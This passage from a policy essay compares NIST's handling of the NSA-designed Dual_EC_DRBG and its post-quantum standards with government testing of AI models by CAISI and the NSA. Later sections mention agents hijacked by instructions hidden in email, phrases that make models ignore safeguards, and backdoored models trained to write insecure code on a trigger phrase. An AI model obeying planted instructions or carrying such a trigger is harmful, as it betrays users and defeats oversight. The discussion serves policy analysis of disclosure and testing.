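They were writing in 2022 and were not sure the situation would last. China had started its own competition for quantum-resistant ciphers, and they thought it could spread its technology by building infrastructure abroad even if foreign standards bodies rejected that technology. They also thought President Trump's first term had made Europeans warier of American promises, though they doubted Europe would break with NIST over civilian encryption.

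### Does continued use show trust or dependence?

Continued use of a standard is weak evidence of trust in the body that issued it when switching is difficult and expensive. A bank cannot easily drop AES, because its partners, its suppliers and the internet's protocols all use it. OpenSSL's developers had to go through a costly certification process just to remove the discredited generator from their certified version. A foreign company that kept using NIST's standards after 2013 may have trusted NIST, or it may have decided that the risk did not justify the expense of switching.

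The cases where people had a real choice are more useful evidence. ISO did not need Simon and Speck and rejected them, and Google chose an alternative to the NIST curves. The NSA had designed both the ciphers and the curves. Two Belgians designed AES, which NIST chose through a public competition, and nobody seems to have abandoned it because of the leaks. This suggests that users lost confidence in the NSA's unexplained choices but kept much of their confidence in the work that NIST did in the open.

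Some NSA designs are still in use. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, relies on SHA-256, a hash function that the NSA designed and NIST published in 2001. SHA-256 has survived years of attacks by outside researchers and, unlike *Q*, has no obvious place to hide a secret number. Users seem able to accept an NSA design if they can test it well enough themselves.

Foreign researchers also choose whether to spend years analyzing NIST's candidates. When NIST asked for quantum-resistant algorithms, it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. Ambition explains some of this, since winning brings worldwide use, but cryptographers would have had much less reason to enter if they had thought the NSA would choose the winner. Preneel, who had expected the recovery to take several years, told Kostyuk and Landau in 2019 that NIST was "doing a good job".

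## Open competitions and the reforms NIST made after 2013

Between 1997 and 2001, NIST found a replacement for DES through an open contest, which a Belgian design won. After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, it promised to work more in this way, hired cryptographers and wrote rules about the NSA's contributions. Researchers from 25 countries later sent NIST their quantum-resistant algorithms, relying partly on its conduct in the earlier contest. NIST's handling of those algorithms is the best test of its reforms so far, and Daniel Bernstein, one of its harshest critics in 2014, thinks NIST has failed it.

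### The contest that produced AES

In the mid-1990s NIST lacked the expertise to write a new cipher standard alone, and after Clipper, cryptographers would probably have rejected anything it produced with the NSA. But the field had grown since the 1970s. According to Kostyuk and Landau, most large technology companies now had people responsible for cryptography, and universities in North America, Europe and Asia did research on it. NIST could use these experts' knowledge if they were willing to help.

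NIST announced the project on 2 January 1997 and asked for comments on the criteria before it asked for ciphers. Most academics stayed away from the first workshop, so NIST held later meetings alongside academic conferences. On 12 September it formally called for an unclassified, published cipher that would be available worldwide without royalties. *Status Report on the First Round* lists the technical requirements, including 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. A 128-bit key has 2⁷² times as many possible values as a DES key. The machine that found a DES key in 56 hours in 1998 would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ years to find a 128-bit key at the same speed.

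NIST accepted fifteen candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard in August 1998, only one of them from an all-American team. Deutsche Telekom's entry dropped out almost as soon as its designers presented it, because six cryptographers, including Biham and Shamir, published an attack on it. Several of the six had their own entries. A contest gives experts a reason to spend months looking for flaws in other people's ciphers, and nobody had such a reason to examine Dual_EC_DRBG.

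NIST narrowed the field to five finalists and judged them on security, cost, and practical qualities such as simplicity. Nobody found a serious flaw in any of them. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* describes the competition among them as "very intense". NIST chose Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard on 26 November 2001. NIST says its validation program had certified more than 5,700 implementations by 2020.

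The NSA did not enter a cipher. It wrote hardware designs for all five finalists and simulated how fast each would run. NIST published the simulation report in May 2000, before choosing the winner, and other engineers could repeat the measurements.

The NSA may also have had less reason to interfere than in the 1970s. By the late 1990s it was turning from breaking ciphers to breaking into networks. Kostyuk and Landau write that it gave up its stricter demands on encryption exports in return for extra congressional funding for this work. An agency that can copy a message from someone's computer before it is encrypted has less need for a weak cipher. AES is good evidence that a civilian agency can run an open contest, but weaker evidence that such a contest could withstand an NSA determined to influence the result.

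NIST ran another contest to choose a hash function after the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang showed in 2004 how to attack an existing one, but it held no contest for the random-number generators, which were then before the ANSI committee.

### If the NSA had reported a secret flaw

During the AES competition, NIST worried about what to do if the NSA told it in confidence that a candidate had a flaw, but it never had to decide. Kostyuk and Landau take this concern from *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid 2021), in which the official responsible for the project recalls its difficulties.

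NIST would have had no good option. If it had dropped the cipher without explanation, cryptographers could reasonably have suspected that the NSA wanted to get rid of a cipher it could not break. Keeping the cipher would have meant recommending something NIST had been told was weak. Publishing the flaw would have solved both problems, but NIST had no power to release the NSA's secrets, and the NSA had kept the attack that the DES tables were designed to resist secret for about twenty years.

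NIST could perhaps have dropped the cipher and admitted that it was acting on classified advice. It had four other finalists of similar quality, so losing one to a false warning would have done little harm. This approach would not work if there were only one good candidate, or if the NSA warned against several candidates, leaving its favorite.

The NSA could also have known of a flaw in the winner and stayed quiet. A contest can't prevent that, but the NSA approved AES for classified information in 2003, so it's unlikely that the agency was hiding a flaw.

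In August 2015, the NSA advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on the switch. It said that quantum computing had made progress and that they should prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. Since the NSA had spent ten years promoting elliptic curves, cryptographers wondered whether it knew of a weakness in them unrelated to quantum computers. Kostyuk and Landau still call the reason unclear. The advice was public and may have been sincere, but outsiders could not check what had prompted it.

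### What the 2014 reviewers could see

The seven outside experts who reviewed NIST's procedures in spring 2014 had about seven weeks between their first conference call and their last report.

The experts also did not see everything. NIST told them that it had not held a formal investigation, only a technical review and an examination of how the document came about. The NSA had to clear NIST's correspondence with it, and NIST could ask the agency to speed this up but could not control it. In the minutes that the board attached to its July 2014 report, NIST recorded that the experts asked whether anyone from the NSA would come to their one full-day meeting, but nobody came.

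The board concluded that NIST had reconstructed events in good faith and as thoroughly as the records and the time allowed. That judgment is fair, but the review couldn't establish what the NSA had done or why. NIST admitted to the experts that not all of the NSA's feedback on draft standards was in the public record. NIST sometimes left out contributors' names because the NSA's clearance process took too long.

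### The rules of 2016

NIST answered the reviewers point by point in February 2015 (NIST, 2015) and published its final rules of procedure in March 2016. Several of these rules directly address what went wrong with the generator.

| What happened with Dual_EC_DRBG | What NIST promised in 2016 |
|---|---|
| The public did not learn that the NSA had designed it | Name the agency that designed an algorithm, even if its staff must stay anonymous |
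| Nobody explained where the point *Q* came from | Describe the origin of any constants in a new algorithm |
| NIST left the bias in without giving a reason | Answer all comments on drafts publicly and explain substantive changes |
| ANSI's committee did most of the drafting, out of academics' sight | Consider how open another standards body was before adopting its work |
| Outsiders had six and a half weeks to comment | Allow at least 30 days for a Special Publication and 90 for a new FIPS |

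The promise about constants is the most useful, though it might not have been enough. It does not require a method that outsiders can repeat, so the NSA could have truthfully said that *Q* was generated "in a secure, classified way". Even so, publishing that statement would have alarmed cryptographers in 2006.

The comment periods NIST promised were shorter than those it had already given. The generator appeared in a Special Publication, and a similar one could now be published after 30 days of comment. However, NIST says that the length depends on a draft's size and complexity, and that it may hold more rounds of comment after major changes.

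Public comments improved the rules before NIST issued them. In the final version, NIST removed the phrase about law enforcement and national security that Access Now had opposed, and stated that it makes its own decisions. Landau had asked what NIST meant by working "closely" with the NSA, and whether the NSA supplied, checked or promoted algorithms. NIST partly answered her by specifying that NSA staff may write documents jointly with NIST, comment on drafts or submit algorithms.

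### What the NSA can still tell NIST in private

NIST's rules do not require it to publish minutes of its monthly meetings with the NSA. NIST promises to acknowledge what it learns there and to credit any contribution that it judges to have significantly affected a standard.

Kostyuk and Landau write that NIST now accepts submissions only in writing, which would leave a record of who suggested each change. Under the published rules, however, NIST will only "encourage" people to use the public comment process, and it expects to receive some information from the NSA in conversation. Rivest had asked that all communication between the two agencies about standards be written and public.

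The law also protects some of what NIST hears, including classified comments and the names of certain NSA employees. If such a comment materially affects a standard, NIST promises to "make every effort to provide a meaningful summary". This promise is the closest NIST comes to solving the problem of the secret flaw. If the NSA warned against a candidate, NIST could at least disclose that classified advice from another agency had influenced its decision. How much more it could disclose would probably depend on the NSA.

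Requests for the two agencies' correspondence under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, face a similar obstacle. NIST says both agencies normally review such records before release and may black out parts of them. The NSA therefore has some control over the evidence outsiders would need to check how much influence it had.

### Promises that NIST kept and others it did not

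NIST's most visible change was hiring more cryptographers. It had four when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and more than three times as many by 2019. It also hosted five or six guest researchers in cryptography a year, some sponsored by foreign governments. In 2015 it put an additional $6 million into cryptography and related security work. Its staff was still well short of Rivest's first goal of about 40 cryptographers, but the added expertise made it much more likely that someone at NIST could recognize bad advice.

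NIST did less about appeals. In its 2015 reply to the advisory board, it said it was "instituting an appeals mechanism" for complaints that it had not followed its own procedures, but the 2016 rules do not contain one. An appeal on procedure would not have helped someone who simply thought an algorithm was weak, though it could have helped a critic whose comments NIST had ignored.

NIST also promised to review the rules every five years, so the first review was due in 2021. In May 2026, the newest item on the web page for its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* project was still the announcement of the 2016 version. NIST may have reviewed the rules without changing them.

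The experts had also asked for new elliptic curves. NIST replied that it knew of no attack on the existing ones but would hold a workshop and ask for comments. It later approved signatures that use a curve related to Bernstein's Curve25519, which gave suspicious users an alternative. It also kept the NSA's curves, including the constants whose origin those users doubted.

NIST also kept Key Wrap, an NSA design for encrypting keys, although the design had no mathematical proof of security. When the experts asked how NIST could evaluate such a design, it answered that cryptographers had analyzed Key Wrap well and that the one known attack required impractically long messages. That is a reasonable defense, and more than NIST offered when critics complained about Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. But NIST applied its new rules mostly to new work and was reluctant to reopen old decisions.

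### Post-quantum cryptography as a test

Most public-key encryption depends on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring large numbers or undoing a multiplication on an elliptic curve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them quickly. No such machine existed then, but a spy could record encrypted traffic and decrypt it once one was built. NIST therefore began looking for post-quantum cryptography, meaning public-key methods that would resist a quantum computer.

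NIST at first avoided calling its post-quantum cryptography project a competition, because its rules for competitions assume a single winner who gives up patent claims. It wanted to approve several algorithms based on different mathematical problems, in case researchers broke one. It narrowed the 82 submissions over several rounds and published its reasons after each.

Outsiders found flaws late in the process. In early 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a signature scheme among the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, an encryption method that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor. NIST standardized neither scheme, and the competition gave researchers an incentive to look for flaws before it decided, though critics can fairly ask how close it came to standardizing a broken algorithm.

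On 13 August 2024 NIST issued its first three standards:

- FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that NIST adapted from a submission called Kyber.
- FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, a signature scheme from the same family of mathematics.
- FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, a slower signature scheme that relies only on hash functions.

In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, according to Regenscheid. HQC is based on error-correcting codes and would serve as a backup if researchers broke ML-KEM.

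The design of ML-KEM makes a backdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG hard to hide. In simplified form, the owner of a key has a secret list of small numbers *s* and a large public table of random numbers *A*, and publishes

*b* = *As* + *e*,

where *e* is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* with school algebra. With them, nobody knows an efficient way, even on a quantum computer. If everybody used the same *A*, whoever had chosen it might have built in a shortcut, much as the designer of *Q* could. Kyber's designers avoided this by having each user's software derive a fresh *A* from a random seed, so there is no shared constant for anyone to distrust. An intelligence agency would instead have to know a better way of solving the general problem, and rival agencies might discover it too.

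### The NSA's part in the new standards

While NIST was still choosing among the remaining candidates, the NSA published its own view of them at the request of the agencies whose systems it protects. It was confident in lattice-based schemes that depended closely on well-studied problems, a family that includes Kyber, and in hash-based signatures. The NSA said publishing its view was part of an effort to be more transparent.

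NIST then chose three lattice schemes and one hash-based scheme. Many academic researchers also preferred those families, and NIST would probably have ended up with a similar list without hearing from the NSA, so the match with the NSA's preference is weak evidence of deference. NIST has said that it alone made the selections and that the NSA's comments did not change them. The NSA at least stated its preference in public, where other cryptographers could dispute it, which it had never done for the generator.

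The NSA also has to use the results. In its *CNSA Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* of April 2024, the NSA (2024) said it had chosen its algorithms from those NIST selected. By the December edition, the NSA (2024) was requiring these algorithms for all products in national security systems that use public standards. This gives some reassurance, but less than it seems to, because the agency also said it had wanted Dual_EC_DRBG for its own use. A general weakness in ML-KEM would endanger the NSA's systems, but a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG that opened only with a secret number would not have.

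### Bernstein's lawsuit over the records

Bernstein did not accept NIST's account of the NSA's role and began filing information requests about the project in 2020. In June 2021 he asked for all records of communication between NIST and the NSA about the project. Eight months later he complained that NIST had produced none. He had filed six requests by then and described the answers as slow and obviously incomplete.

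Daniel J. Bernstein sued NIST in federal court in Washington in August 2022. He had won a case against the government in the 1990s over its restrictions on publishing encryption software. He had also helped design several submissions, including one that competed with Kyber and another that became SLH-DSA. That gives him a motive to find fault, but he also knows the candidates better than almost anyone.

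Slow answers are not evidence that the NSA tampered with the algorithms, because federal agencies are often late with records requests and NIST needs the NSA's review before releasing their correspondence. But NIST had committed to "open and transparent processes" for this kind of work. If it had published a log of its contacts with the NSA during the project, as Bernstein proposed in 2014, he would have had much less to sue over.

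### Is Kyber-512 as strong as AES?

Kyber comes in three sizes, named for the number of secret values in a key: 512, 768 and 1,024. NIST required the smallest to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which it estimated would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. Kyber's designers thought the best known attack on Kyber-512 would take about 2¹⁵¹ operations, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 2¹³⁵ to 2¹⁶⁵, a range that includes NIST's threshold.

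The uncertainty comes largely from memory. The attacks store enormous lists, and fetching an item from a very large memory takes much longer than a simple calculation. In 2023 Bernstein accused NIST of exaggerating the effect of memory by multiplying the work of fetching data and the work of calculating, when it should have added them.

An example with round numbers makes the difference clear. Suppose that an attack takes 2⁹⁵ steps, each with 2²⁵ calculations and a trip to memory that costs as much as 2³⁵ calculations. The total is

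2⁹⁵ × (2²⁵ + 2³⁵), or about 2¹³⁰.

Multiplying all three numbers would give 2¹⁵⁵, which is 33 million times too high and well above NIST's threshold. The correct figure is below the threshold.

Dustin Moody, the mathematician who led the project at NIST, stood by the rating but replied that there was no scientific certainty on the question and that intelligent people could disagree. NIST kept the smallest size in the 2024 standard and recommended the middle one as the default, a sensible precaution that suggests it did not consider the margin comfortable.

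Even 2¹³⁰ operations are out of reach in practice, since a machine that did a trillion a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. But attacks improve, and an algorithm with a thin margin today may have none in twenty years. The NSA requires the largest size for national security systems. It also requires AES with 256-bit keys, and its secrets may have to last for decades, so its choice of size may be weaker evidence for Bernstein's side than his supporters might think.

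The argument is more like the one over the DES key in 1976 than the one over *Q*. Anyone can check the calculations using the published algorithm and attacks, and users who think NIST is wrong can choose a larger size. If NIST made an error, it seems outsiders could find it.

### Using the new method without the old

When browsers began to adopt ML-KEM, they usually ran it together with Curve25519 and combined the two results into one key. An attacker has to break both to read the traffic. In TLS, Curve25519 adds 32 bytes in each direction, compared with more than 1,000 for the middle size of ML-KEM.

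In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes TLS and other internet protocols, took up a proposal to let TLS use ML-KEM on its own. Bernstein and others objected. They pointed out that researchers had broken SIKE after years of study, and that Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real connections alongside Curve25519, which kept those connections protected against ordinary computers. The working group's chairs found enough agreement to go ahead. Bernstein appealed, arguing that they had dismissed substantial opposition, and the dispute continued into 2026.

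The NSA's position mattered because its purchasing rules create much of the demand for using ML-KEM on its own. The agency says it has confidence in the new algorithms and does not require suppliers to combine them with older ones for security. Bernstein suspects the agency wants to weaken everyone's protection. Supporters of the proposal answer that it would be optional, that a second algorithm means more code and more mistakes, and that the older algorithm will be useless once a large quantum computer exists. NIST permits ML-KEM both on its own and combined with an older algorithm.

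Bernstein's technical argument is stronger for now. The older method is well tested and takes little computation, and using it alongside the newer one protects users if either algorithm turns out to be weak. People who use both have less to fear from news such as the agencies' vague warning of December 2026, whichever algorithm it concerns. But a poor engineering choice does not prove a plot, and the NSA has stated its preference openly. Suppliers who disagree can keep both methods unless a customer insists otherwise.

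NIST's rules also don't cover the IETF dispute. NIST can run a careful contest, but other bodies and large buyers then decide how people use the winning algorithm.

### Cuts to NIST's staff

NIST's independence now depends on having enough staff who can evaluate the NSA's advice, so a government can undo that reform by cutting staff, without changing any rule. The Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce reached NIST in 2025. Matthew Scholl, who headed the division that employs the cryptographers, was among those who left. He had been its acting chief during the 2014 review, so NIST also lost some of its first-hand knowledge of what had gone wrong.

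NIST chose HQC that same year and last updated its advice on switching to the new algorithms, *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, on 5 November 2026. But a smaller staff has to maintain these standards, answer critics and check other agencies' contributions, and the checking is easy to neglect because nobody outside NIST would notice.

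## Where the comparison with AI testing holds and where it fails

NIST put Dual_EC_DRBG into a document that engineers followed when they built products, while CAISI tests models that companies have already built. The NSA therefore has less opportunity to weaken an AI model than it had to weaken a standard, but it can influence what testers look for and who hears the results. Nobody has published evidence that an agency has tampered with an AI test. Scenarios below without a named source are inferences from the agencies' interests and from what happened in cryptography.

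### Five features side by side

| Feature | Cryptographic standard | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies on it | Anyone whose software uses the algorithm, often unknowingly | Officials, selected companies and buyers who learn the result |
| Whether outsiders can check it | Yes, though they may be unable to rule out a hidden key | Yes for public benchmarks on released models, no for classified tests |
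| What an intelligence agency gains from a weakness | Access to foreign messages | Ways into foreign computers, and a head start with new tools |
| Who holds the expertise | In the 1970s mostly the NSA, later academics too | Mostly the developers, with the NSA strong on attack methods |
| What tampering would look like | A constant of unexplained origin | A missing question, a convenient threshold or an unpublished result |

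Juniper's customers relied on Dual_EC_DRBG without having heard of it, whereas an AI test affects people through decisions they make themselves. If a bank learns that a model can write working attack code, it still has to decide whether to repair its systems, and a wrong test result harms the bank only if it leads to a bad decision. Since June 2026 some results have had more direct consequences, because the government asks to see models above the threshold before their release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but stresses the extent of the system supporting it, including classified benchmarks that the NSA administers.

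Expertise is also spread differently. NIST had few people outside the NSA to ask about the random-number generator. CAISI is short of experts too, but it can turn to the companies, which know their own models best. The NSA claims "deep technical expertise and extensive threat insights" for its Super Intelligence Security Center. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said in a statement to Gold that CAISI adds national security expertise to the company's own testing. CAISI could defer to the developers, who want tests that find no problems, as easily as to the NSA.

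### How a conflict of interest could affect a test

The clearest conflict would arise if NSA testers found a weakness in a model that foreign officials also use. Many organizations let AI agents read email and act on it, and an attacker can sometimes take over an agent by hiding instructions in a message. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to such hijacking than American ones. Testers who found a reliable way to hijack an agent could tell the developer, or keep quiet and use it to reach a foreign ministry's files.

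An unreleased model could itself also be useful to the agency. Staff testing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws will learn of flaws nobody else knows about, and could exploit them in the weeks before other trusted partners get the model.

The NSA has its own uses for these models. Its cybersecurity chief expects analytical work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Parts of the agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 but lost it in June during a supply-chain dispute involving the company (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). An agency that depends on a supplier may also be reluctant to publicize faults in the supplier's product.

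Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, did not confirm in August whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. According to ExecutiveGov, such access could take several forms, such as a service the company hosts or a copy inside a government-controlled environment. A developer can monitor how a model is used on its own servers, but it would have much more trouble telling a test from an operation on the government's machines.

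Security guidance is the part of this work closest to a cryptographic standard, because companies build the advice into their systems and contracts. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes a paper on risks in the AI supply chain, from training data and hardware to outside services. The agencies recommend that buyers use the paper when setting requirements for vendors. If the NSA knew of a serious risk and left it out, buyers might never ask vendors about it. But outsiders could discover the risk, and the allied agencies might notice the omission.

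The risk of a convenient threshold depends on who sets it. In McDermott's reading, in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order gives that decision to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA together, which would make abuse harder than if the NSA's director decided alone.

Withholding a finding takes the least effort of all. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times, that CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing its findings if security agencies gained more control. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy.

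### How agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw

The US government already has a procedure for one of these conflicts. When an agency learns of a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who will usually fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's systems. Agencies decide which to do through the vulnerabilities equities process, where "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake.

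Under the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a demonstrable, overriding reason to use it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The process covers only flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. An agency submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA, and the secretariat notifies the other agencies. Those with a stake then discuss how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether the maker can fix it and how useful it is for spying. If they cannot agree, a review board decides, and an agency that objects can take the matter to the National Security Council.

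The Commerce, Treasury, State and Energy departments sit on the board along with the intelligence agencies, and the NSA's interception and protective staffs both take part. This gives civilian officials a formal say that NIST's staff did not have over Dual_EC_DRBG. But the board works in secret and depends on agencies to submit what they find.

The available figures come largely from people inside the process or close to it. Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, said the agency had historically disclosed about 90 percent of the flaws or slightly more, according to Pindrop. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, an academic who had studied interviews, public documents and budgets, estimated that the NSA was keeping only dozens. His audience at a security conference had guessed hundreds or thousands. The two claims are consistent, but a percentage doesn't measure how serious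 the remaining flaws were, and an agency would naturally keep the most useful ones.

In 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a severe flaw in Windows instead of exploiting it. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* notes the praise the agency received but doubts that the episode proved a lasting change. The disclosure does show that the NSA's defensive side can win an internal argument about a very widely used product.

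Officials discuss flaws one by one, and AI now threatens to uncover too many for that procedure to handle. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey 2026) argues that the government must therefore change the process. The article also recalls that the NSA itself had wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

### Whether the process covers AI models

The 2017 charter applies to "information systems and technologies", which seems broad enough to include AI, but it does not mention AI models, and no agency appears to have explained publicly how it applies the charter to them. The charter probably covers some flaws in AI models and not others.

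A mistake that a model finds in a web browser is an ordinary software flaw, and an agency that learns of it should submit it. The same goes for a bug in the program that runs the model. A phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards is harder to classify. The charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features and the discovery that a system has no security by design. An agency could argue that such a phrase falls under one of these exclusions, since the model is only responding to text, as it always does.

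The process also assumes that someone can repair the flaw. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) found in *Securing AI* that this assumption fits machine learning poorly, because a weakness usually comes from the training data and not from a mistake in one line of code. In one competition to make image-recognition software harder to fool, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and doctored pictures still deceived it more than half the time. OpenAI once left a known bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. These examples are old, and developers now adjust their models often. But an agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret could still argue that disclosing it would help attackers more than defenders. Lohn and Hoffman note that Britain does not disclose flaws in products that are vulnerable by design, but they would tell users about such flaws so that users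 could take precautions.

A flaw in one model may also exist in competing models. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that reporting a transferable flaw before companies have fixed it can increase the danger, and proposes a center to coordinate disclosure. Confidentiality rules make coordination harder. The charter allows agreements with outside partners to limit what the government discloses, and the June order puts the government's access to unreleased models under nondisclosure rules. A developer would probably hear about a flaw in its own model, but other companies with the same flaw might not.

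The order's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, does not fill this gap, because it handles flaws that AI finds in other software. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it, and it reports validated flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Its purpose is to get flaws repaired, but because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, NSA staff might see a steady supply of flaws before they are fixed. How Gold Eagle and the older process work together will therefore matter a good deal.

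### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models offer some evidence on whether policy can shape a ranking. In September 2025 CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to Digital Watch, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's were four times as likely as the American ones to repeat inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, included a "CCP alignment score".

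Digital Watch links the DeepSeek report to the White House's AI Action Plan, which aims both to assess foreign AI and to secure American leadership. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick declared that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The scores may well be accurate, but a foreign reader would notice that CAISI chose to examine one rival government's influence, and that the Commerce Secretary, who oversees it, used the results to promote American products.

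The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026) allows a closer check, because it includes a comparison with DeepSeek's own results. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On four of CAISI's nine, DeepSeek V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6, and on two it trailed by one and five points. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on the remaining three:

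- ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose questions are not public.
- PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built.
- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking exercises that CAISI assembled from a university's training platform. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks.

Using private test questions is normal. CAISI said it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which scores to report. But outsiders cannot check when CAISI made its choice, and they cannot run PortBench themselves.

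CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

The computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's final scale, a model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800.

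CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, which affects the size of the gap between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each had one benchmark, and DeepSeek did badly on both, while three mathematics contests on which it did well shared one area. In a simple average of the nine scores, DeepSeek is about 5 points behind Opus. Averaging by area widens the gap to about 8. This is a rough check, since CAISI's method is more elaborate than an average. Equal weighting is reasonable, because otherwise mathematics would count three times as much as cybersecurity. But someone who wanted to show a larger or smaller lead for the United States could do so through a choice of weights that looks purely technical.

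Other details in the report suggest that CAISI's staff were trying to be fair. They reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they had set up the model correctly. They noted that their results on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. They found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 report had called DeepSeek's models more expensive.

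Praise from American companies is weaker evidence of CAISI's neutrality than the same praise would be from a developer that had done badly in a CAISI test, or from a government that buys from both American and Chinese companies. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing, but OpenAI competes with the Chinese companies CAISI ranks.

Anyone can download DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, and repeat the public parts of the evaluation. The White House's program excludes open-weight models, so its secret tests will concentrate on models that outsiders can examine only after release and only through the developer's service.

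### What makes AI testing less vulnerable

By recommending Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST helped put a weakness into products. If CAISI missed a danger in a model, people might fail to guard against it, but the mistake would not add a weakness to the model. The mistake would also matter for less time, because developers replace models within months, while an algorithm can stay in network equipment for years.

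Whoever held the generator's secret number could have read other people's traffic for as long as those people used the published points. No AI test is known to give anyone an advantage as lasting and exclusive. The nearest equivalent is a trigger phrase in the model itself. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that a model can already be trained to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, and then, for example, to write insecure code. Someone who doesn't know the phrase might test the model for a long time without coming across it.

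But a tester does not train the model, so the NSA would need the developer's cooperation or a way to tamper with the training data to plant a trigger phrase. Using the phrase on a company's service could leave a record of it, and the next model might not respond to it. *AI Integrity* recommends exercises in which intelligence agencies would test the security of AI companies' computer systems and private firms would try to corrupt the models. This division would keep intelligence staff away from the work that most resembles planting a backdoor.

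Developers can also repeat many tests on their own models, and other evaluators can do so after release. A developer has a strong incentive to challenge a test that wrongly makes its model look dangerous, but little reason to dispute one that wrongly makes it look safe. An agency hiding a useful flaw would also want the model to look safe, so checking by developers is weakest against deliberate concealment, the main concern raised by the cryptographic record.

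Secrecy is easier to justify for AI tests than it was for the generator. Cryptographers gave attackers almost no help when they published the generator's bias, but a tester who publishes the exact steps by which a model helped design a pathogen could get people killed. An agency that wants to hide something can therefore give the same reason for secrecy as one that is protecting the public.

### Classified tests and shared flaws

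These differences protect outsiders much less when the tests are classified. Gjøsteen found the generator's bias from a published draft, but an academic cannot study a classified benchmark, and nondisclosure rules may keep the developer from discussing it. Britain's published tests are a useful but not fully independent check, since its AI Security Institute consults a branch of GCHQ, one of the NSA's closest partners.

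The absence of a secret number in AI is also only partly reassuring. An agency that kept quiet about a weakness in a popular model could not stop others from finding it, and several companies' models may have similar weaknesses. Juniper's intruder had to replace a constant inside the product to get access for himself, while someone attacking an AI model would only have to discover the same trick. Lohn and Hoffman mention the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit Britain's National Health Service through a known flaw in old versions of Windows. The attackers used a tool that is widely believed to have come from the NSA, which had lost control of it.

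The NSA has a practical reason to report flaws in AI models, because American officials use them too. *AI Integrity* reports that more than 60 percent of federal employees use AI every day. If the agency kept a flaw secret to use against a foreign ministry, a foreign spy service could use the same flaw to get into an American department. But the same was true of flaws in Windows, and the agency still kept some of those secret.

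## Which safeguards would carry over to an AI institute

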